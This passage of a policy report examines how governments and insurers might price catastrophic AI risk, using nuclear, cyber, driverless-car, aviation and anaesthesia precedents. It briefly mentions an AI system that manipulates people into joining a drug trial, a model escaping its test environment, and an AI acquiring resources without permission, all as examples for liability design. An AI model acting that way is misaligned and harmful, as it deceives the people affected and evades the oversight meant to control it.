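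The government charged for its promise, but it did not base the fee on any losses. The fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, so $500 million of cover for a 3,000-megawatt reactor cost $90,000 a year. That would have been enough only if a full loss happened less than once in about 5,600 reactor-years. McClure calls the charge very small and the protection in effect a subsidy.

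Before the private insurance pools insured a reactor against damage, one of their engineers inspected it thoroughly. The insurers then gave it points for its design, its use, its power and how well its structure would contain an accident, and multiplied the points by a base rate. If an inspector later found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service, the insurers could suspend the cover immediately.

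They also excluded nuclear accidents from almost every ordinary policy, because each company had already committed as much to the pools as it could afford to lose. This also sent nearly all nuclear claims to the same few organisations, which avoided the kind of scattered record that silent coverage has produced for AI.

A decade of experience changed the insurers' rates very little, because a meltdown could cost many times more in a second than any earlier nuclear loss. The two largest losses, both from overheated reactor cores, had cost about $1 million and $2 million. The pools' property losses and expenses came to about 55 per cent of premiums, which McClure says would normally have justified lower rates.

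### How good was the guess?

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Trout compares two estimates of how often a serious accident would happen. Insurers' premiums implied about one in 400 reactor-years, while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 government review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

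The insurers' figure is less impressive than it first looks because it is based on premiums they set after Three Mile Island, when they already knew about the accident. Trout takes the figure from a 1981 report on paying for reactor decommissioning, where it was inferred from the premiums of the time.

A better test uses older premiums. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified about the risk at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Insurers then charged $1,000 for each extra $1 million of cover at the top of their range. After expenses, $580 of that was left to pay claims, enough to cover one accident of that size in about 1,700 reactor-years. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, applied the same method to smaller accidents and compared the results with what had happened.

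| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Melted reactor core | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, as Wood applies it | Accident as costly as Three Mile Island | 1 in 33,000 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing the public $40 million to $95 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing the public $21 million to $40 million | 1 in 1,060 |
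| Premiums in 1981 | Serious accident | 1 in 400 |
| Experience up to 1979 | Accident as costly as Three Mile Island | 1 in about 500 |

Wood put the claims from Three Mile Island at $25 million. The 1973 premiums therefore implied that such an accident was about half as likely as experience then suggested, while the government's large study was wrong by a factor of 66. The insurers had almost no past losses to go on, but their own money was at stake, and their estimate was much closer than the government's.

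One accident is still weak evidence. If the true rate had been one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one in 500. That makes the official figure hard to believe but does not exclude it. Wood also points out that a premium is not a forecast. Insurers set these rates by judgement, and part of the price may have been profit or payment for taking an unusual risk. In that case, they thought accidents were rarer than the table suggests.

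The premiums also contained no information about the accidents that worried Congress most. In 1973, insurers offered at most $95 million of cover and would not sell more at any price. The federal nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that the insurance pools had $140 million available at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and eventually paid about $71 million, including the cost of lawsuits that lasted until 2003.

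### Inspections after Three Mile Island

Insurers had inspected reactors from the start. After the Three Mile Island accident, power companies also began to inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how INPO sends teams into plants and passes on good practice, and how the industry's mutual insurer accepts only INPO members. In one case, INPO told a power company's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored its warnings, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

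The commercial insurers' inspections affected premiums, because their engineers rate each site and can add a surcharge. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's findings and with INPO's safety index, which is normally secret, so the ratings seem to have reflected real differences in safety. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the insurers also had a reason to inspect besides the risk of accidents, since they increasingly expected claims from workers exposed to radiation in routine operation.

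Companies had a financial reason to care about each other's plants too. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has made every reactor owner contribute after an accident that exhausts the private insurance, whoever caused it. An owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With about 95 reactors, that would raise more than $2.3 billion a year. Setting up such a scheme doesn't require estimating the chance of an accident, since owners pay only once the damage is known.

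It is harder to establish whether all this made reactors safer. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, credits the partnership of government, insurers and power companies with making commercial nuclear power possible, which is different from making it safer. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that their rate had fallen since the 1970s. The changes after Three Mile Island seem to have reduced the number of moderate accidents, but losses remained very heavy-tailed. The study put the chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years at 50 per cent.

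The study is a weak test of the American system because it counts accidents at civil nuclear sites generally, and the two worst, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened where American insurers and INPO had no authority. But its pattern is plausible because inspectors see many small faults and can learn from them, whereas a catastrophe may come from a combination of events that no inspector has seen.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for charging for insurance before the data exist. For that to work, engineers needed access to every plant, insurers' losses had to be capped, and the government had to take on most of the risk above the cap for very little money.

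### Cyber insurers priced the risk and did little to reduce it

Insurers began selling cover for computer attacks in the late 1990s, before any American law made companies disclose one. The first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data took effect in California in 2003, and every other state eventually followed. These laws shaped the insurance market. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, because those were the only incidents insurers had figures for.

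Companies could keep most other attacks secret and usually did, for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Congress did not pass a general reporting duty for critical industries until 2022. Large insurers did not set up CyberAcuView, a company to pool their cyber data, until 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies.

The cyber insurance market did fairly well without the data, judged by insurers' profits. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Even so, Trout reports that the average loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) for American cyber insurance that year was 32.4 per cent, lower than before. Among the insurers with the largest and most complex policies, only about the worst 5 per cent paid out more than they received.

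Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money, then increased claims so fast that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout treats the rise as an unforeseen effect of the coronavirus pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff date it to 2019 and 2020 and blame attackers who had changed their methods. The pandemic began in early 2020, so it cannot explain the increase before then. Both accounts agree that insurers did not foresee the rise from their past claims, which is the point that matters for AI.

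Prices returned to normal within a few years, so insurers could quickly correct a mistake about the whole market. They had much more trouble telling a careful customer from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how most insurers used long questionnaires that missed important details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. Insurers then based premiums mainly on a customer's revenue or industry. If premiums depend only on revenue, two retailers with the same revenue might each pay $50,000, even if one of them spends $100,000 on better security.

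More thorough inspections might have helped, but cyber insurers worried that customers would move to a rival that asked fewer questions. Nuclear insurers did not have this problem because their pools had almost no competition. CSIS similarly concludes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' claims about their security.

The insurers' claims files were also less useful than they should have been. Insurers often appoint lawyers to oversee attack investigations. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, those lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. An insurer could therefore pay thousands of claims and still not learn which safeguards would have prevented the attacks.

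Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did little to make their customers more secure. They base this on how insurers behaved, and do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. Some insurers did require basic protections such as a second login step, which may have prevented some losses. But if premiums barely depend on security, they probably did little to encourage it. An AI charge based on either revenue or training compute would have the same weakness.

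### Driverless cars had reports, mileage and a human comparison

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, when almost nobody had data on how often the cars would crash. The legislature did not need to estimate expected harm because it fixed the amount of cover and left insurers to set the premium. The state's collision reports and annual mileage figures started at about the same time.

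Federal reporting came later, in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes.

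The first results showed that a crash count alone is not enough to compare companies. In about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers might not hear about a crash unless a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers against comparing companies because it had not collected the number of miles driven.

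NHTSA has amended the order several times. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days, set a $1,000 damage minimum for reporting minor driverless crashes, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car. These changes saved companies work on unimportant reports, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

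Waymo published the mileage of its driverless cars, which was the missing figure needed to calculate crash rates. By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Company researchers used the mileage and crash reports to compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, and found that the cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries.

In 2024 researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims as another check, comparing 25.3 million driverless miles with a record of human drivers that covered more than 200 billion miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 26 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, and Waymo had two. Because there were so few claims, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is wide, from about 1 to 28 per cent of the human rate, but even the top of that range would be a large improvement.

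Waymo took part in both comparisons, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders could check its crash reports against police records and other drivers' claims. The comparison works because a claim for a broken leg means much the same whether a person or a computer was driving. It works much less well for deaths. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in America, so one would expect only about 0.3 deaths over 25.3 million miles with average human drivers. An insurer could learn almost nothing about the death rate from a record with no deaths at that distance.

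NHTSA also had the power to find out when a report was false. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which investigators learned of from the video. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. If NHTSA had relied on Cruise's reports, its database would have listed one of the most important crashes of the year as a fairly ordinary collision.

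### Pilots reported near misses

Airlines were liable for injuries to passengers long before they had a way to share reports of near misses. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that the airline was at fault when a passenger was injured on an international flight, and capped what it had to pay. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for several proposed AI incident databases, began in 1976.

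It was prompted by a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration first tried to collect incident reports from pilots itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over. NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

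Flying has become far safer since 1976, but it is unclear how much incident reporting contributed. Over the same decades, airlines also adopted ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and new teamwork training. Researchers also have no comparison group, because no group of airlines flew without the reporting system. Individual reports have led to specific repairs, however, such as corrections to confusing charts.

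NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because pilots choose what to report. The effect on insurance is even harder to isolate, because airlines' premiums depend heavily on a few very large losses and on how much money insurers have available. Premiums jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, which had nothing to do with pilots' mistakes.

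Aviation's reporting system is good evidence that people will report embarrassing errors to someone who cannot punish them, but it is almost no evidence that insurers could use such reports to set premiums. Airline insurers can calculate accident rates because governments separately investigate every serious crash and count every flight.

### Anaesthetists learned from lawsuits

In anaesthesia, liability came first and supplied the incident data. American patients had been suing over botched anaesthetics for decades, and by the early 1980s anaesthetists were paying some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files. Volunteer anaesthetists read closed claims and recorded what had gone wrong, how badly the patient had been harmed and what the insurer had paid. Existing AI incident laws mostly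 fail to collect this information.

The Closed Claims Project soon found a pattern that no single insurer or hospital could have seen clearly. In a 1990 analysis of 1,541 claims, about a third involved problems with breathing, and 85 per cent of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries. The necessary devices already existed, including one that clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood and another that detects whether the patient is breathing out carbon dioxide.

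Trout and colleagues say that the project helped cut deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. The timing broadly fits, since anaesthetists adopted the monitors during the late 1980s and early 1990s, and their average premium fell by more than a third, after inflation, between 1985 and 2005.

But the profession adopted its first national monitoring standards in 1986, four years before that analysis appeared, so the project cannot have caused them. Hospitals linked to Harvard had adopted standards even earlier. They recorded ten serious accidents in about 757,000 anaesthetics before the new standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. Even if the standards had made no difference, there was about a one in five chance of so few accidents in the second period. Experts also disagree about how far the death rate fell. A widely quoted figure of one death in 200,000 or more applies best to healthy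 patients, and some later studies found rates more than ten times as high.

The severity of an injury also biased the reviewers' judgements. In an experiment, 112 anaesthetists read case descriptions that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who thought the care had been appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. People who review AI disasters may make the same mistake and infer carelessness from severe damage.

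Even with these reservations, the project is the most encouraging precedent for everyday AI harms. It turned secret settlements into a shared list of causes without revealing patients' names. It did not produce a loss rate, because the files contained no count of the operations that went well. It also depended on earlier lawsuits. A government that shielded AI developers from liability until enough data existed would cut off this source of data.

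### When early data helped

Across these industries, early data were most useful when the technology changed slowly, many similar units were in use, someone recorded how much they were used, and an investigator could check what had happened. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met these conditions.

| Case | Stable technology | Many similar units | Known amount of use | Power to investigate |
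|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank operational risk | Partly | Yes | Poorly measured by income | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Dozens of reactors | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber insurance | No | Yes, but with shared software | No | Weak |
| Driverless cars | Partly | Yes | Yes, where companies publish mileage | Yes |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anaesthesia | Yes | Yes | Not in the claims files | Through medical records |
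| Frontier AI developers | No | No | Known only to developers | Partial |

AI developers are furthest from meeting the stability condition. A reactor inspected in 1965 was still much the same in 1975, whereas a developer may replace its best model several times a year. Cyber insurance is the closest match, and a few years of claims did not prepare insurers for the next kind of attack.

The next difficulty is the small amount of data. In 1981, about 70 American reactors gave insurers about 70 reactor-years of experience a year. Five frontier developers would supply five developer-years, and running many copies of one model adds little independent evidence because the copies share its faults. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers about refunds, happen often enough to produce useful statistics, so for those harms AI looks more like anaesthesia or driving than like nuclear power.

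Legislators could fairly quickly require developers to report usage figures, much as Waymo publishes its mileage, and empower investigators to check incident reports. They cannot raise the number of frontier developers to 70 or stop the technology from changing, so catastrophic AI risk would remain closer to nuclear power in 1957 than to any industry that priced its risks from experience.

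## Can a charge or capital requirement be set without a loss history?

A harm can be priced without a loss history, as American insurers did for nuclear accidents before any commercial power reactor had melted down. But someone has to supply the figure that the loss history would have provided. Under the proposals for AI, it would come from expert surveys, from insurers and investors with money at stake, or from a court after something has gone wrong.

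### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for anyone else to cover. Every developer above a threshold of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey. If the agency estimated the harm from a disaster at $500 billion and the experts gave a model of a given size a 0.4 per cent chance of causing it, the fee for training that model would be $2 billion.

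The experts would include the developers, who know things about their models that outsiders do not but have an obvious reason to call the risk low. The government cannot pay them for being right, because the disaster may never happen. Trout would score all the experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted.

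Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether the annual risk is above 1 per cent. Forty say yes, but on average the experts predicted that 25 would. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. (Prelec uses geometric averages, and this example uses round figures.) A yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, although more experts said no. A separate score rewards good predictions. An expert who predicted 40 would get the maximum of zero, and one who predicted 25 would get about −0.05.

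The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above 1 per cent will usually expect more yes answers than a colleague who does not, and so will expect the share of yes answers to exceed the average prediction. If enough of the others answer honestly, each expert can expect their highest score by answering honestly too.

The payments would have to be very large to outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee. If the fee is $500 billion times the average of 100 estimates, a developer that answers zero instead of 2 per cent saves $100 million on one training run. Trout suggests either scaling up the payments or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Ignoring the answer removes the reason to understate the risk but may create a reason to overstate it, because a higher answer would still raise competitors'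 fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers.

Even if all this worked, the scores reward honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who shared the same mistake would report it sincerely and score no worse for it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fee would also do little to encourage safeguards if it depended only on effective compute. A developer that improved its security would pay less only if the experts concluded that all models of that size had become safer, and its rivals' fees would then fall just as much. To reward individual developers, the agency would have to ask the experts about each company's safeguards, and the experts would need audit results and incident reports to answer.

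Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic funding, which favours projects with several backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. A company could exploit the formula by posing as four contributors, so the government would have to check who was paying.

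### Putting a cost on imagined disasters

Trout leaves a government agency to estimate the cost of each disaster, and insurers could help. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) recommends copying the "data call" that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Treasury officials describe an attack that has never happened, and insurers estimate what they would lose. The 2026 scenario combined a fuel-laden cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the programme must take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

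This method should work fairly well for estimating the cost of an AI disaster, because a week without a major cloud provider would cost hospitals and banks about the same whether a terrorist or an AI agent caused the outage. But the Treasury does not ask insurers how likely the attack is, and setting a charge requires both the cost and the likelihood.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that underwriters estimate the probability too, while separate teams write the scenarios. Their mathematical model divides disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. A charge based only on past losses leaves out the second and third groups. Adding imagined disasters corrects part of this, but the charge then depends on how many scenarios the teams write. If each scenario had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing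 a $500 billion loss, 20 scenarios would justify a charge of $1 billion, and 40 would justify $2 billion.

Insurers' record suggests that writing scenarios is still worthwhile. Trout compared how insurers had priced several kinds of catastrophe and found that they handled recognised risks reasonably well, even with little data. They failed badly with risks they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the coronavirus pandemic.

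### Making other developers pay the unpaid damages

Shared residual liability, like the payments that reactor owners share after a nuclear accident, does not require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. He compares this with bank deposit insurance, where a government formula sets each bank's contribution by combining several measures of its risk.

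Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes a $500 billion disaster. Another developer has 50 per cent of the remaining companies' compute, 30 per cent of their parameters and 40 per cent of their revenue. If Friedman's formula gives these three measures equal weight, the second developer's share is 40 per cent of the unpaid $450 billion, or $180 billion.

To calculate each developer's share, the government would need compute and revenue reports but not incident reports. Developers could reduce their shares by booking revenue through another company or by relying on smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but the three inputs he names do not measure safeguards.

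The main attraction is that developers would have a reason to watch one another. In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion refused to spend $1 billion on security that would cut its chance of causing the disaster from 3 to 2 per cent. If four other developers could together pay $200 billion, the same security would save them $2 billion in expected payments. They would gain by insisting on it, even if they had to pay for it themselves. This works only if they can observe a competitor's practices and if courts would hold the first developer liable. Even then, $250 billion of the damage would remain unpaid, and possibly more, since an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company.

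Friedman's main safeguard against recklessness is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything. He notes that bankruptcy might destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery. His alternatives include a fixed dollar threshold and loans that the developer would have to repay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes using smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. He defines a near miss as an accident that injured somebody, since a court needs a plaintiff, but could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages because the deception suggests that the system might do something catastrophic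 if it had the chance.

The size of the punitive damages award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 for every $500 billion disaster, a court can make the developer pay for the whole risk by adding $500 million to the damages in each near-miss case. If there are only ten, the court would need to add $50 billion to each, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare.

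The court would therefore need the same unknown ratio that makes near misses hard to use in pricing. It would have detailed evidence about one event, but different juries might reach very different figures. Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects some developers to spend more on lawyers instead of safety.

Weil's proposal would also make reporting harder to enforce. If reporting an incident exposed a developer to $500 million in punitive damages on top of $5 million in ordinary damages, a $1 million fine for not reporting would deter even less. A developer could also settle privately before a jury considered the larger risk. Courts would need protected logs and independent investigations much more than the developer's own account.

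### Compulsory insurance and an industry mutual

An insurance mandate leaves the risk estimate to an insurer, which loses money if it charges too little. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that insurers base premiums on a developer's training compute, test results and scale of deployment. Insurers would charge more when they had little evidence, so a developer could save money by letting them inspect its systems. A frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would prompt a new assessment.

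Insurance works this way only if the developer would otherwise have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that without liability, insurance would probably not make companies bear their costs. If the law protects a developer from a claim, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge for the risk.

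Insurers can also be judgment-proof. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $2 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $500 billion one. Weil concedes that premiums would therefore not reflect the most extreme risks, but he argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, would reduce the extreme risks too.

Trout would design the insurance mandate for catastrophes. Only a few leading developers would have to buy insurance, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He would not let a developer use a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and that covers only the developer. With a captive, the developer's own money would still be at risk, and no outsider would question its safety.

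Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at yearly premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Premiums at the higher rate would pay for a full loss every 10 to 17 years, not counting investment returns. Part of the price compensates insurers for not knowing the risk, so it does not imply that they expect catastrophes that often.

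Trout expects the insurance market to fail much beyond $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they did not. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to those members. Leung and colleagues also consider member-owned insurers plausible where the members face similar risks and can buy further cover for large losses.

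An AI mutual would have very few members, and they might share the same faults. Five developers with $2 billion of cover each could claim $10 billion after one common failure. If they each paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need ten years without a claim to collect that much, so it would have to start with borrowed money or outside reinsurance. The members would also all want low premiums, especially if the government paid for losses above the limit. Trout proposes requiring a high rating from an independent agency that judges insurers' finances, but that agency would face the same shortage of data as the mutual.

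Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would at least discourage excessive activity, and that insurers could refuse cover to companies without basic protections.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also buy protection from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims can be paid even if whoever owes them has gone bankrupt.

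The yearly payment is the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss as compensation for risk. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the fund and a multiple of four to six, so developers would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the fund each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That would cover at most 0.1 per cent of a $500 billion disaster, although the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

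No data support the expected loss of 2 per cent. With a multiple of five, the same $50 million would buy $417 million of cover at that figure, $4.2 billion if the expected loss were 0.2 per cent and $167 million if it were 5 per cent. Investors might eventually correct a bad estimate by refusing to buy the bond, but they could also refuse because they did not understand it.

A safety index based on independent tests and audits would adjust each developer's payments. Incident reports could improve the index, but developers would be tempted to do well on whatever it measured and neglect everything else. They could also dispute what counted as a disaster that triggers a payout. Requiring a court judgment before any payout would be accurate but slow. Tying payouts to a measurable event, such as an AI system obtaining a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster but might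 miss a catastrophe that took another form.

Leung and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed a suitable measure to trigger payment on a catastrophe bond for AI. Trout and colleagues add that investors would know far less than developers about the risk, so somebody would still have to inspect and assess it. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber market. An AI disaster bad enough to trigger payment would probably also lower the value of investors' technology shares.

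### Private cover with the government behind it

Several proposals would combine these sources of money. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) recommends compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest. CSIS prefers the arrangement used for nuclear power, in which the industry pool pays only after private cover runs out. It describes an AI version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and the government covering losses beyond both.

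CSIS cites Trout and colleagues for the figures of $500 million and $13 billion, which are the approximate sizes of the first two layers in the American nuclear scheme, not estimates of how much harm AI could do. Trout and colleagues say the proportions in their own diagram for AI are only illustrative.

If the industry pool held $20 billion, the government would bear $479.5 billion of a $500 billion disaster. A fair yearly charge for covering that loss would be about $480 million per developer if the annual chance of the disaster were 0.1 per cent, and $14.4 billion if it were 3 per cent. Layers determine who pays first, but the government still bears the part of the risk that is hardest to price.

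A government that charged too little would subsidise dangerous work, which is roughly what happened with the early nuclear fee, so CSIS wants incident data first. It also wants the law to specify what counts as a covered event, how large a loss triggers payment and which official decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. Developers might likewise try to have a costly accident classed as a national catastrophe so that taxpayers would pay.

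The government could ask for something besides money in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements and transparency rules. They also propose that the government give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous abilities.

### Capital requirements

Proposals for AI capital requirements are much less developed. One informal suggestion from 2026 would make developers hold reserves equal to a share of their token revenue, the money they earn from customers' use of their models. The share would be 1 to 3 per cent for narrow systems with mostly verified outputs, 5 to 10 per cent for general models that had passed outside tests, and 20 to 35 per cent or more for powerful models whose reasoning nobody could verify. A developer with $20 billion of token revenue would hold $1 billion to $2 billion under the middle range and $4 billion to $7 billion or more under the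 highest.

These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of loss. They also leave out an important source of danger. A model that a company uses only internally earns no token revenue, so it would need no reserve, yet most of the break-ins of 2026 occurred during training and testing.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and focuses on internal use. For a riskier model, the required "buffer" would be more testing, tighter network isolation, fewer tools or slower deployment, rather than money. Mehta measures how much damage a model could do by multiplying its effective compute by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach.

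A model with an effective compute of 10<sup>27</sup>, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 would score 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A smaller one with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.9 would score 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and face stricter controls. But reach can change in minutes if a model escapes its test environment, so Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most extreme system in the industry, so autonomy scores would not change if every model became twice as autonomous.

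Mehta would also count hours of red-teaming, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. Under the suggested weights, an hour of testing with access to a model's internals would count five times as much as an hour with only its public interface. Developers could pad the total by repeating easy tests, so Mehta would discount duplicated work. A third measure would score how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

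Neither the access weights nor the token-revenue idea has a track record, and there is no evidence yet that either would predict losses or make a developer safer. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. The token-revenue idea is at an even earlier stage.

Even with better measurements, a reserve requirement would not give a developer more reason to prevent a disaster that would already bankrupt it. A developer worth $50 billion stands to lose all of it in a $500 billion disaster, whether or not a regulator makes it set aside $10 billion of that as a reserve. The requirement does help victims, because it stops the owners from spending the reserve or paying it out as dividends.

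If the developer instead raised $10 billion of new money, it would have $60 billion to lose. The $1 billion security measure would then reduce its expected losses by $600 million, up from $500 million, which is still less than the measure costs. Capital improves a developer's incentives only up to the amount held, and victims would bear the other $440 billion of the damage.

The rule would give developers more reason to invest in security if it required less capital from safer ones. If reserves cost 8 per cent a year more than they earn, cutting the requirement by $6.25 billion would save the $50 billion developer $500 million a year. Together with the $500 million reduction in its own expected loss, that would just cover the cost of the security. But the regulator would have to know how much the security reduced the risk, which is the same information it would need to set a charge.

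### A provisional charge for three developers

Suppose a government decides to charge developers now for the risk of a $500 billion disaster and correct the amount later. In a survey, experts' central estimate is that a developer with a reference amount of effective compute and ordinary safeguards has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the disaster each year. Some respectable experts say 0.1 per cent and others say 3 per cent. The basic charge is therefore $2.5 billion, but it would be $500 million using the lowest estimate and $15 billion using the highest.

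Officials multiply the basic charge by the square root of a developer's relative compute, so four times the compute doubles it. They halve the result for strong safeguards and double it for weak ones. These rules are guesses too, but they give each developer a way to pay less:

- Developer A has four times the reference compute and strong safeguards, so its multiplier is 1.
- Developer B has the reference compute and weak safeguards, so its multiplier is 2.
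- Developer C has a quarter of the reference compute and ordinary safeguards, so its multiplier is 0.5.

After a year, no disaster has happened. The three developers' multipliers add up to 3.5, so the year counts as 3.5 years of operation at the reference risk. If the officials' uncertainty is as large as their estimate, the credibility formula lowers a starting estimate of 0.5 per cent to 0.49 per cent. It lowers an estimate of 3 per cent to 2.7 per cent and barely changes one of 0.1 per cent.

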